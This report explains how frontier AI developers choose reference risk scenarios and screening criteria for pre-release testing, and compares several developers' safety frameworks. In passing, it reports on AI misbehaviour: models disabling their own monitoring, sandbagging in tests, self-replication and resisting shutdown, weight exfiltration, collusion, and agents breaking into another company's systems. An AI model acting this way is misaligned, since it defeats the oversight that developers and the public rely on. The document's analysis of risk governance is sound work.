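# Choosing reference risk scenarios for testing frontier AI models before release

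## What a reference risk scenario is and why developers test only a few

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is built. Before releasing one, large developers test whether it could contribute to severe harm, such as a biological attack, a crippling cyberattack, or a loss of human control over the model. They can think of far more harms than they can test for, so they write out a few paths to severe harm, called reference scenarios, and build their tests around those. "Reference scenario" is Google DeepMind's term. Meta uses "threat scenario", and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, uses "systemic risk scenario". A developer usually announces its choice of scenarios in its safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it assesses and what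 it does about them.

One of the scenarios in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* concerns a small cell of people with low or moderate skill. With a model's help they become able to carry out complex chemical or biological work, and a known type of weapon with medium impact comes within their reach. That short description has several parts:

- The hazard, meaning a source of possible harm before anyone has judged how likely or severe it is, is a model with extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry.
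- The actor is the small cell, whose members lack the training to do this work alone.
- The steps are everything the cell has to get through. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the full sequence for such a weapon as design, acquisition, production and deployment. Meta does not publish the detailed steps of its own scenario, because it is still weighing transparency against security.
- The outcome is the spread of a known weapon to people who could not make one before.
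- The model's contribution is whatever it adds to textbooks, search engines and the cell's own effort.

The model's contribution is the hardest of these to pin down. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a broad agreement to look for specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions that meaningfully cut the expertise, resources or time a low-skill actor needs. Developers also want scenarios in which the harm is net new, meaning it could not happen at that scale, through that actor or at that cost without frontier AI.

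Changing one part of a scenario produces a different scenario that needs different tests. In another of Meta's scenarios, a well-resourced group of skilled people procures a high-impact agent and scales up its production. For the low-skill cell, Meta's list of enabling capabilities (the things a model must be able to do for the scenario to succeed) includes summarising technical material for a non-expert. The list for the skilled group leaves that out, and the capability that matters there is PhD-level knowledge of the specific agent. A test of how well a model teaches beginners is therefore good evidence about the low-skill scenario but weak evidence about the skilled one, even though both belong to the same risk domain, the broad group of related hazards that Meta labels chemical and biological.

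A threat model describes who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what help from the model. It does not have to include a human attacker. In one of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios, the model itself disables or corrupts the systems that monitor it. The scenario ends at that safeguard failure and does not describe the eventual catastrophe, because Meta considers many such catastrophes not reasonably foreseeable, while it can identify and measure a monitoring failure today.

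"Scenario" is also used more loosely, which causes confusion. When Meta reports testing its Muse Spark model against "thousands of scenarios", it means individual situations designed to expose weaknesses. A reference scenario is much broader, and a developer might run hundreds of these test situations to learn about a single reference scenario.

### From a list of hazards to a release decision

The work runs along a chain, and each link depends on the one before it.

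| Stage | What the developer has at this point | In the example of the small cell |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list | Every source of possible harm that anyone has proposed, unranked | A model's knowledge of biology and chemistry, among many other entries |
| Selected risk | A risk that meets the screening criteria, the stated conditions for focused testing | Chemical and biological weapons |
| Reference scenario | A written-out path to severe harm | People of low or moderate skill complete complex laboratory work with the model's help |
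| Enabling capability | Something the model must be able to do for the path to succeed | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant sub-specialty; explaining it to a non-expert |
| Test | A measurement of that capability | Expert probing, or a study of what people achieve with the model |
| Release decision | Release, release with safeguards, or hold back | At its "high" risk level, Meta deploys only after safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

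According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start from a catastrophic event and ask how a model might enable it, or start from what models can do and project how that could go wrong. The Forum says good threat modelling combines the two. Meta starts from outcomes, arguing that the catastrophes worth preventing change more slowly than the capabilities of any given model. It then monitors models during training for capabilities that could enable those outcomes, and runs further tests when they appear.

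Tests often measure a capability only indirectly. Before deployment, OpenAI runs scalable evaluations on each covered model. These are proxy tests, meaning that each takes fewer resources than measuring a capability directly, and the developer treats its score as a sign of that capability. Low scores on some of these evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, but a high score does not establish that it has. Low scores also call for some caution, because OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

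Coverage is the share of hazards on the broad list that a developer's completed tests provide evidence about. Even excellent tests give poor coverage if they all address the same two or three scenarios.

### Why depth forces a selection

Testing a risk in depth means looking for the most a model could do in that domain when a skilled person pushes it. In its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to run its evaluations on versions of the model fine-tuned for the particular misuse, with tailored prompts, and to have specialists in each domain build the tests. Little of this work carries over to other domains. Testing a model tuned for hacking reveals almost nothing about its abilities in chemistry, and judging a laboratory protocol takes different experts than judging an intrusion campaign, so each added domain requires nearly as much work as the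 first.

Experts are scarce, and a developer needs them at several points. Meta consults them in workshops to identify outcomes and scenarios, when it designs new assessments, and during red teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful help out of the model. Studies with human participants add further expense. Finding out whether a model really helps beginners eventually requires having beginners use it and measuring what they achieve. OpenAI uses human expert red teaming and "resource-intensive third party evaluations" as additional evidence to validate the results of its scalable tests.

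Developers rarely publish what resources such work takes, but agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026 allow an estimate. One assessor, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not incentivise models to subvert their developers' intentions, according to the newsletter writer thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If all six work full time, that is 24 person-months, or six for each claim. This gives only a rough order of magnitude for other tests, because the claims concern a model's tendencies, and a study of novices in a laboratory would need different resources. The other three assessors also have narrow briefs, so the four specialist organisations will together examine only a handful of questions, even with deep access. Transluce, for instance, will look for what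 OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations miss, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Developers cannot buy some of the knowledge they need to test certain scenarios. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", because the expertise is secret and the law restricts information and equipment. Meta notes that for certain catastrophic risks it will have to work with government officials, who have the knowledge needed for a proper assessment. A private developer can write a nuclear scenario, but it may be unable to check whether the steps are right or whether the model's answers would work.

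Time also limits testing. Developers can test intermediate versions during training, but the version they intend to release exists only at the end, and each week of testing after that delays the product. A four-month study is hard to fit between the end of training and release unless it starts well before the model is finished. However, the length of that period is partly the developer's choice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, describes new evidence requirements that slow the company's releases. In it, OpenAI also says it has held back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

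These constraints justify selecting scenarios, but they do not justify any particular number. A developer with more money or time could test more, except where the necessary knowledge is classified. The Frontier Model Forum offers an argument that does not depend on scarcity. Many developers already have ordinary risk management for a broad range of harms, and safety frameworks add scrutiny for the few that are extreme, which keeps effort in proportion to likelihood and impact. On this view, ordinary risk management still covers the harms that the frameworks omit. Meta similarly assigns harms that unfold gradually or that people can partly remedy to other safety processes. How reassuring this is depends on how good those other processes are.

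### Choosing the risk and choosing the scenario

Developers first choose which risks to test and then which scenarios will represent each risk, though these two choices are often confused. They choose the risks using screening criteria. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's 2025 criteria require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Meta uses four similar criteria. Developers then choose scenarios within each risk that meets the criteria. In its report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind says it made rough estimates of the harm in different chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios and used them to decide which to prioritise. It warns that the estimates are highly uncertain because historical data is lacking.

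OpenAI's governance framework has one category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the category name alone would give a reader the wrong idea of what OpenAI tests. OpenAI builds safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats and gives priority to biological evaluations, while it is still developing its threat models for nuclear and radiological risks. Harmful manipulation is a starker example, because OpenAI lists it as a systemic risk but thinks that monitoring after release may deal with it better than model evaluations beforehand.

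A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. It determines how much help along the scenario's path to harm is too much. Meta has lowered its threshold while largely keeping its scenarios. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, quotes Meta's earlier framework, which describes the small cell in almost the same words as the current one. The earlier framework defined thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute", which is a lower bar because a model can contribute substantially to something that was possible without it.

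Meta typically tests a version of the model without its safety mitigations and assigns a risk level before deciding which protections are necessary and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes thresholds for dangerous capability from thresholds for acceptable deployment, so a developer can still release a model that crosses the capability threshold if its safeguards are good enough.

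Anyone judging a release needs to know which of these decisions is in dispute. Strict thresholds don't resolve the complaint that a developer picked the wrong scenarios, because a threshold applies only to capabilities that someone thought to measure.

### Where the practice came from

In 2023, METR introduced the idea of such policies and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That October, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) already treated risk assessment, thresholds and mitigations as separate practices. It warned that developers were unlikely to define tests that would detect all the identified risks reliably enough, and suggested that they also use exploratory findings and expert forecasts.

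OpenAI's beta framework followed on 18 December 2023 and is the clearest early statement of testing a few things thoroughly. OpenAI would "go deep" in four tracked categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy) while watching broadly for dangers not yet identified. It wanted a "relatively compact" set, partly for operational efficiency. It also had a more ambitious aim, and chose the four categories in an attempt to find the minimal set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. If every catastrophe had to cross one of a few tripwires, testing only those would miss very little. Meta makes a milder version of this argument, that many paths to loss of control run through the same few control mechanisms.

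OpenAI called its list of risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and looked for gaps, in part through a public contest. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a prize of $25,000 in API credits for each of the ten best submissions identifying unusual but plausible areas of risk.

The practice spread in May 2024, when sixteen companies at the Seoul summit agreed in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish policies of this kind. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies. The policies from that period are no longer current. OpenAI replaced its beta policy in April 2025 with a version that tracks three categories, and in August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting that version too, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

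## Reducing a broad hazard list to the risks that get focused testing

Screening only removes risks from the list, so a hazard missing from the initial list gets no focused testing, however good the screening criteria are. Developers therefore build that list from several kinds of sources, each with its own gaps.

### Building the hazard list

Published work is the easiest source of hazards to use, because researchers, regulators and companies have already sorted many AI harms into taxonomies. Meta reviews the literature when it looks for new risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a wider range of sources that also includes the company's own research, feedback from academics and independent specialists, industry bodies, the US government, and legal and policy requirements.

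A taxonomy can only contain harms that someone has already described, so it lags behind the models. Its entries also tend to be topics, such as cyber offence, that don't specify an actor or steps, so two reviewers can agree that an entry belongs on the list while picturing different harms. The lists are not independent of each other either. OpenAI read other companies' updated frameworks before revising its own, so an entry that appears on five lists may have come from one author.

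Workshops can produce paths to harm that no taxonomy contains, because a microbiologist can correct an engineer's guess about laboratory work on the spot. Meta, for example, brings together experts, including outside specialists where relevant, to identify catastrophic outcomes or threat scenarios that its framework lacks. If they find any, Meta designs new assessments to test for them. It repeats the exercise periodically, and also runs it in advance to check whether models with new capabilities may pose novel risks.

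The results depend heavily on who takes part. Pathogen specialists will mostly propose pathogens, and nobody will propose risks from a field that isn't represented. Meta acknowledges "quite considerable divergence in expert opinion" about how AI capabilities will develop and when, and says it cannot claim to have anticipated every scenario. Staff who would have to build the assessments may also have a reason to propose few outcomes, since each new outcome commits the company to building another assessment.

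Incident records include failures that no workshop predicted. OpenAI collects possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press, and Meta counts near misses as well as serious incidents. One company's incident can also put a hazard on another company's list. After OpenAI disclosed that its model had breached Hugging Face, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had broken into real-world systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

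The record of past incidents includes only harms that someone noticed, while developers are mainly looking for harms without precedent. OpenAI acknowledges this and says that net-new risks may require significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred. Near misses help because they can reveal how a severe harm could happen before it does.

Open-ended probing, in which skilled people explore a model without a fixed set of questions, can reveal abilities that nobody had thought to list. Meta does something related when it compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models and uses its performance relative to expectations as a trigger for further evaluation. However, probers find only what they think to try, and the next model may do things that this one cannot. A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging and treats as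 a subject for research. Even when probing reveals an ability, someone still has to work out whom it could hurt and how.

Using all of these sources helps, though perhaps less than it seems to, because the same specialists may write the papers, attend the workshops and do the probing.

### The criteria in full

OpenAI first screens loosely for capabilities that present a real risk of severe harm. It may make such a capability a Tracked Category, which gets focused testing, or a Research Category, which does not yet get it. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets all five of OpenAI's criteria. Meta also wants a risk to meet all of its criteria, of which it has four.

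| Criterion | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI enables | Someone can identify a causal path to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that testers can simulate |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe (Meta: "catastrophic") | A plausible threat model in the area would create severe harm | The outcome would have large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects |
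| Net new | Nobody can currently bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, through that actor or at that cost) with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without frontier AI | The same, but with no date, and with "general-purpose AI" in place of "frontier AI" |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | The same, for catastrophic impacts |

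OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Meta's criterion has no numerical threshold. The two lists of criteria are similar because OpenAI based its list partly on Meta's earlier framework, so their agreement is weak evidence that these are the right criteria.

OpenAI screens capabilities, so one sufficiently bad scenario can bring a whole area, such as cybersecurity, into the tracked group. Meta screens outcomes and must justify including each one. Its three cybersecurity outcomes are cheaper attacks on ordinarily defended systems, automated exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale. Meta's approach takes more work, but it makes clearer which risks passed the screen.

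OpenAI measures each tracked capability before every covered deployment, sets thresholds for it, and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses one. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, reviews and approves the threat model. OpenAI also commits to publishing information about the evaluations for each tracked category when it makes a major deployment.

### Self-improvement, autonomy and nuclear weapons

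OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2. The company divided the 2023 framework's single category for model autonomy and reached different decisions about the parts.

OpenAI kept AI self-improvement as a risk for focused testing. It defined this as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI also had separate evaluations for this ability. A model reaches the lower of two thresholds, "High", if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with what they had in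 2024. One way to reach the higher threshold, "Critical", is to produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

The case for keeping self-improvement in the tracked group is weakest on severity, because faster research does not kill anyone by itself. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and risks might emerge faster than its oversight practices could identify and deal with them. This is very close to how it describes some research categories, which pose no direct risk but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. Tracking self-improvement is still defensible, because losing oversight would make every other risk worse. But none of the five criteria mentions effects on other risks, so OpenAI seems to have relied on an unwritten consideration.

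OpenAI moved autonomous replication and adaptation to the research group. This is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. OpenAI said its threat models for this ability and for long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough for tracking, though both capabilities could qualify later. The definition may be part of the difficulty, because it covers only harm that the model causes without using capabilities from a tracked category. A self-copying model that supports itself by hacking therefore falls largely under cybersecurity. The remaining set of crimes is narrower, and it is harder to describe a convincing path from those crimes to thousands of deaths.

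Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a sequence of actions without human direction that is long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI had already warned, in its entry on cybersecurity, that a model that has this ability and can bypass sandboxing or monitoring might compromise the company's ability to track and mitigate "all other risks". The potential severity was therefore clear, and the decision depended on the state of the threat model.

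OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research group, for two reasons. The first is that the work needs classified settings, which is a problem of measurability and implies nothing about the size of the risk. The second is that an attacker with a model's help would still lack things such as fissile material and specialised equipment, which suggests that the model adds less risk. Meta emphasises this second reason, arguing that access to materials is a stronger bottleneck than the expert-level information a model could provide.

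A developer that copies the decision to leave a risk out of focused testing should record its reason, because the follow-up depends on it. If the reason is that materials are scarce, the developer should watch for changes in access to them. A developer that cannot measure the risk needs a government partner that can, and until the risk is measured it has no grounds for calling it small.

The case for moving radiological weapons is weaker. These weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so an attacker needs neither a working bomb design nor fissile material. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct", but the obstacles it describes all concern nuclear weapons. It does not say which criterion radiological weapons failed. They may have fallen short on severity, since OpenAI says nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe.

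OpenAI still works on both risks. It builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making such weapons and tests whether its models refuse to answer them. But a model that refuses reliably may still have dangerous knowledge that a determined user can extract.

### What happens to risks that fall short

For each research category, OpenAI undertakes to develop the threat models further, to invest in rigorous ways of measuring the capability, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It also reviews the latest research periodically. The Safety Advisory Group receives the results and considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend a change in practice or in the framework. OpenAI adds a potential response for each category:

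| Research category | Potential response |
|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Use testing methods that overcome it, or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Convert it to a tracked category |
| Undermining safeguards | If a model reaches High or Critical in any tracked category, require a safeguards case that holds up against the behaviour |
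| Nuclear and radiological | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

The obligations are much lighter than those for tracked categories. OpenAI does not promise to measure a research capability before each release, and has set no threshold at which that capability alone would stop a release. Its response to long-range autonomy takes effect only if the model also has a high enough rating in a tracked category. OpenAI's Astra model met that condition when the company rated it Critical for cybersecurity. But this provision would not require a report for a model with unusual autonomy and no High rating in any tracked category.

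Meta's counterpart is a group of "emerging" outcomes, which might be catastrophic and deserve investigation now, but the methods for evaluating them are too immature. The group includes nuclear and radiological risks, as well as "physical autonomy", for instance a model that directs a swarm of commercial drones to injure people far more easily than human operators could. Meta sketches a test that might rule out the drone scenario. If a model cannot fly a simulated drone from down the street to a particular piece of furniture inside a house, it probably cannot do so with a real one.

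Two other loss-of-control outcomes are in the same group. In one, people lose the ability to understand, review or override a model's decisions, perhaps because long dependence has eroded their skills. In the other, a model escapes containment, for example by copying its own weights out of the company or acquiring money and computing power. Neither Meta nor OpenAI therefore gives autonomous replication full testing.

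Meta's commitments here are looser than OpenAI's. Meta says it will continue to consult threat-modelling experts on whether and how to evaluate nuclear and radiological risk, and that it "may" define the drone test in future. It reviews its whole framework at least once a year and could promote these outcomes then, but it has not attached a response to each of them as OpenAI has.

### What each criterion removes

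Plausibility is the easiest criterion to defend. If nobody can describe how a model would lead to a harm, testers do not know what to measure, and any result would be hard to interpret. But this criterion also leads reviewers to favour harms with familiar mechanisms. A hazard that arises from millions of ordinary interactions, with no attacker and no single decisive step, is much harder to describe as a causal path than a bomb plot, largely regardless of which is more likely.

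Meta avoids this problem for loss of control by ending its scenarios at a failed safeguard and assuming that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. The assumption may well be right, but it means Meta has not had to show that the last part of the path is plausible. A developer could select other diffuse hazards for focused testing in the same way if it can name an intermediate failure that would be serious in itself.

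The measurability criterion protects the framework from empty promises, because a company's commitment to halt at a certain level of danger means little if the company cannot tell when a model reaches that level. But whether a risk meets this criterion depends on the state of evaluation science, not on how dangerous the risk is. If two risks are equally severe and equally likely, the one with the better test gets the attention, which then improves the test further. Money spent on measuring the neglected risk might do more good.

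Because Meta includes simulation in its definition of "plausible," a risk that testers cannot simulate fails on plausibility, which most readers would take to mean that it is unlikely. OpenAI's separate criterion distinguishes risks that cannot be tested from risks that are unlikely. Meta partly corrects for the confusion by explaining that its emerging outcomes need better evaluation methods.

The severity bar keeps scarce experts on the worst harms. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many harms below it. Small harms that happen often are an awkward case. Suppose a model contributed to 1,000 separate incidents with 20 deaths each. The total would be 20,000 deaths, well past OpenAI's figure, though no single incident would come close. OpenAI's definition of severe harm does not specify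 whether to count by incident or in total, and the choice decides whether such a risk passes. (Its governance framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, uses a much lower bar and counts single incidents.)

The last criterion is that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. If a harm builds slowly and people can reverse it, a developer can respond after release, so testing beforehand is less useful. A slow harm still meets the criterion if nobody can undo it, but that is hard to know in advance. In Meta's example of eroding human oversight, the loss might look easy to reverse for years, and by the time intervention became infeasible, the period when acting was easy would have passed. A reviewer will therefore exclude this risk if they apply the criterion to the early years, but keep it if they apply it to the end state.

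Reviewers can also apply the criteria generously. Meta describes its fraud outcome as "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Losses from fraud accumulate victim by victim, and people may recover some of them, which makes this outcome very different from an instantaneous and devastating event. Meta may have good reasons for including fraud, since scams are a serious problem on its own platforms, but its inclusion suggests that the criteria leave plenty of room for judgement.

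Both developers respond to complaints about exclusions by pointing to their other safety processes, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework. This response is reasonable up to a point, and OpenAI's refusal testing on nuclear questions is an example of such a process. But outsiders can check these processes less easily, because the companies' frameworks commit them to publishing results for the risks they select and include no comparable commitment for other risks.

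Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in his critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argues that the whole point of a preparedness framework is to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. He is writing about persuasion, but the objection applies more widely. A company that requires mature threat models and good measurements before it tracks a risk will tend to add the risk late, once people understand it well. Research categories are OpenAI's best answer to this objection, and the answer would be stronger if OpenAI ran even a crude test of each category before every major release.

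### Net new, and the choice of 2021

The net-new criterion keeps testers from spending months on harms that anyone could already cause with publicly available information. It removes harms that AI makes somewhat more common without changing who can cause them or how much damage they do. Because the criterion refers to the outcome "as described", whoever writes the description has a good deal of control over which harms it removes. For example, "a phishing campaign" is not net new, because criminals ran them long before language models, but "a phishing campaign that writes a personal message to each of a million people for a few hundred dollars" might well be.

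The baseline developers compare a model with also matters. OpenAI's example is the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Its High threshold for biological and chemical risk likewise depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to 2021's tools. OpenAI kept that baseline in its 2026 governance framework.

Comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed date prevents small increases in risk from accumulating unnoticed. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 5 per cent of the time with 2021 tools, each new generation of models adds 5 percentage points, and a developer treats an increase of 15 points as significant. If the developer compares each model with the previous one, the increase is always 5 points and no model ever counts as significant. If it compares the same models with 2021 tools, the increase reaches 15 points by the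 third generation and 25 by the fifth.

Meta excludes AI from the baseline in a different way. Its criterion compares a risk with what people could do without general-purpose AI, whatever the year. That should prevent the same slide, and it avoids tying the comparison to an ageing date. But in Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people, the control group has textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A risk could therefore qualify as net new against a world without AI, but Meta would then test each model only for what it adds to the models already available, which would bring back the slide.

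The 2021 baseline also has problems, and they get worse each year. Researchers cannot easily give a control group the internet of 2021, especially now that search engines include AI-written answers. Tools unrelated to AI have also improved since then, so a comparison with 2021 may attribute some of that improvement to the model. That error would at least overstate the risk rather than understate it. OpenAI uses 2024 as the baseline for self-improvement, which makes sense for comparing researchers' productivity. But the difference shows that the date needs to be justified separately for each category.

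OpenAI's baseline can also change in response to competitors after a risk has passed the screen. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The risk stays on the tracked list even if the requirements are lowered.

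### How a strict screen loses risks that qualify

Requiring a risk to meet every criterion has a cost that is easy to overlook. Suppose that a risk truly meets all five, and that reviewers recognise this on any one criterion with probability 0.9. If the five judgements are independent, the risk survives them all with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

Reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time on each criterion would thus drop about 41 per cent of the risks that deserved focused testing. To keep 90 per cent of those risks, they would need to be right about 98 per cent of the time on each criterion. With four criteria, reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time would keep about 66 per cent of these risks, up from 59 per cent. However, Meta's "plausible" criterion requires two judgements, one about the path and one about simulation, and a reviewer can get either wrong.

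The strict screen does keep out most risks that do not belong. Suppose a risk fails only one criterion, and reviewers wrongly pass it on that criterion with probability 0.1. Its chance of passing the other criteria is 0.66, so it gets through the whole screen with probability 0.1 × 0.66, or about 0.07. The screen therefore wrongly admits 7 per cent of near misses and wrongly drops 41 per cent of qualifying risks. It would work well if unnecessary tests were the worse mistake. For catastrophic harms, wrongly dropping a risk is probably worse, because that risk goes without focused tests, while testing a wrongly admitted one uses some money and expert time.

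Real judgements are not independent, because the same people usually make all five with the same evidence, and someone who finds a risk far-fetched is likely to mark it down on several criteria. A qualifying risk would survive with probability 0.9 if the five judgements were always all right or all wrong, and with probability 0.5 if errors never coincided, so that each wrong judgement eliminated a different risk. Positive correlation is more likely than negative, and it raises the average survival rate above 0.59.

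This is only partly reassuring, because the errors may cluster on particular risks. Suppose reviewers judge each criterion correctly with probability 0.98 for the half of qualifying risks that are familiar, and with probability 0.82 for the unfamiliar half. The average is still 0.9, but familiar risks survive 90 per cent of the time and unfamiliar ones only 37 per cent. Overall survival rises slightly, to 64 per cent, but most of the risks lost are the new kinds of harm that a broad hazard list is meant to catch.

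All of these probabilities are illustrative, because OpenAI and Meta do not publish in their frameworks how often their reviewers disagree. A developer could measure its own rate of disagreement by having two groups screen the same list separately and comparing the results. It could also require a risk to pass only four of the five judgements. A qualifying risk would then pass screening with probability 0.92, but so would about 69 per cent of the near misses, and full testing for all of those would be expensive. A risk that passes four could sensibly go into a research category instead, as long as someone re-examines it. If the same people re-examined it with the same evidence, they would mostly repeat the original mistake.

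### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal, much of the framework dates back to 2023, and OpenAI is rewriting it because models are approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there. The Next Web connects the rewrite to Astra, which had come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

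In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, the company designated Astra as its first Critical model and applied the existing framework.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appears to have had no successor as of 1 December 2026, so its five criteria and research categories still apply. OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published its governance framework in May 2026. Four months later, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it thinks should come before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This may or may not be the promised rewrite. The placement of long-range autonomy in any new version deserves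 a close look, because OpenAI left it out of the tracked group on the grounds that the threat model was immature, and OpenAI's own agents have since broken into another company.

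## Which risks developers and laws select, and where they disagree

All seven developers compared below select biological and chemical weapons, and six select cyber offence. They agree much less about nuclear weapons, loss of control and manipulation.

Developers publish their lists under different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, xAI a Risk Management Framework and Amazon a Frontier Model Safety Framework. OpenAI has two rows, for its Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework. The last row instead draws on a report of test results, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested models from several companies. Each row describes the edition dated in it. Developers revise these documents often, so anyone who relies on a row should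 check for a later edition.

| Developer and edition | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control, and AI research by models | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy and replication under research | Left out |
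| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | All four, with priority for biological | Selected | Selected; tiers exploratory except for self-improvement | Selected; no tiers described |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Biological and chemical | No formal threshold | Sabotage by the model; automated research | Left out |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | All four | Selected | AI research; exploratory work on misaligned models | Selected |
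| Meta, 2026 | Biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological "emerging" | Selected, with large-scale fraud | Selected; escape from containment "emerging" | Left out |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction | Selected | Selected | No separate domain |
| Amazon, February 2025 | All four | Selected | Automated AI research | Left out |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | Biological and chemical | Assessed | Autonomous AI research; deception and scheming; self-replication; collusion | Assessed |

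Developers have explained some of the gaps. OpenAI and Meta hold back from selecting nuclear weapons as a risk because building them requires classified knowledge and scarce materials. Google DeepMind said it added manipulation to build on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people. OpenAI left manipulation out because it believes the risk does not meet its definition of severe harm.

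Shanghai AI Laboratory has the longest list, with seven areas. It assessed collusion, in which several models coordinate towards a harmful end, and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other machines without help. It found no model past any of its "red lines", but it placed most models in an intermediate "yellow zone" for persuasion. Its list is not directly comparable with the others, because reporting on these areas once does not commit anyone to test them again or to hold back a release. OpenAI makes both commitments for its shorter list of tracked categories.

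A single company can also have two lists of risks. Anthropic set no formal cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025 for California's new law covers cyber offence, sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone asking whether a developer "covers" a risk therefore needs to know which document the answer comes from and what the developer has promised there to do about that risk.

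### What the law makes developers include

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties still apply to providers that don't sign. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories go through a risk-management process for each major decision, such as a release or a large training run, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a commentary by the Dutch non-profit ALLAI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

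The process begins with identification. Under Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory takes these steps:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model, working from five types: risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It has to consider general research, information about this model and similar ones (including incidents and near misses), and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has communicated.
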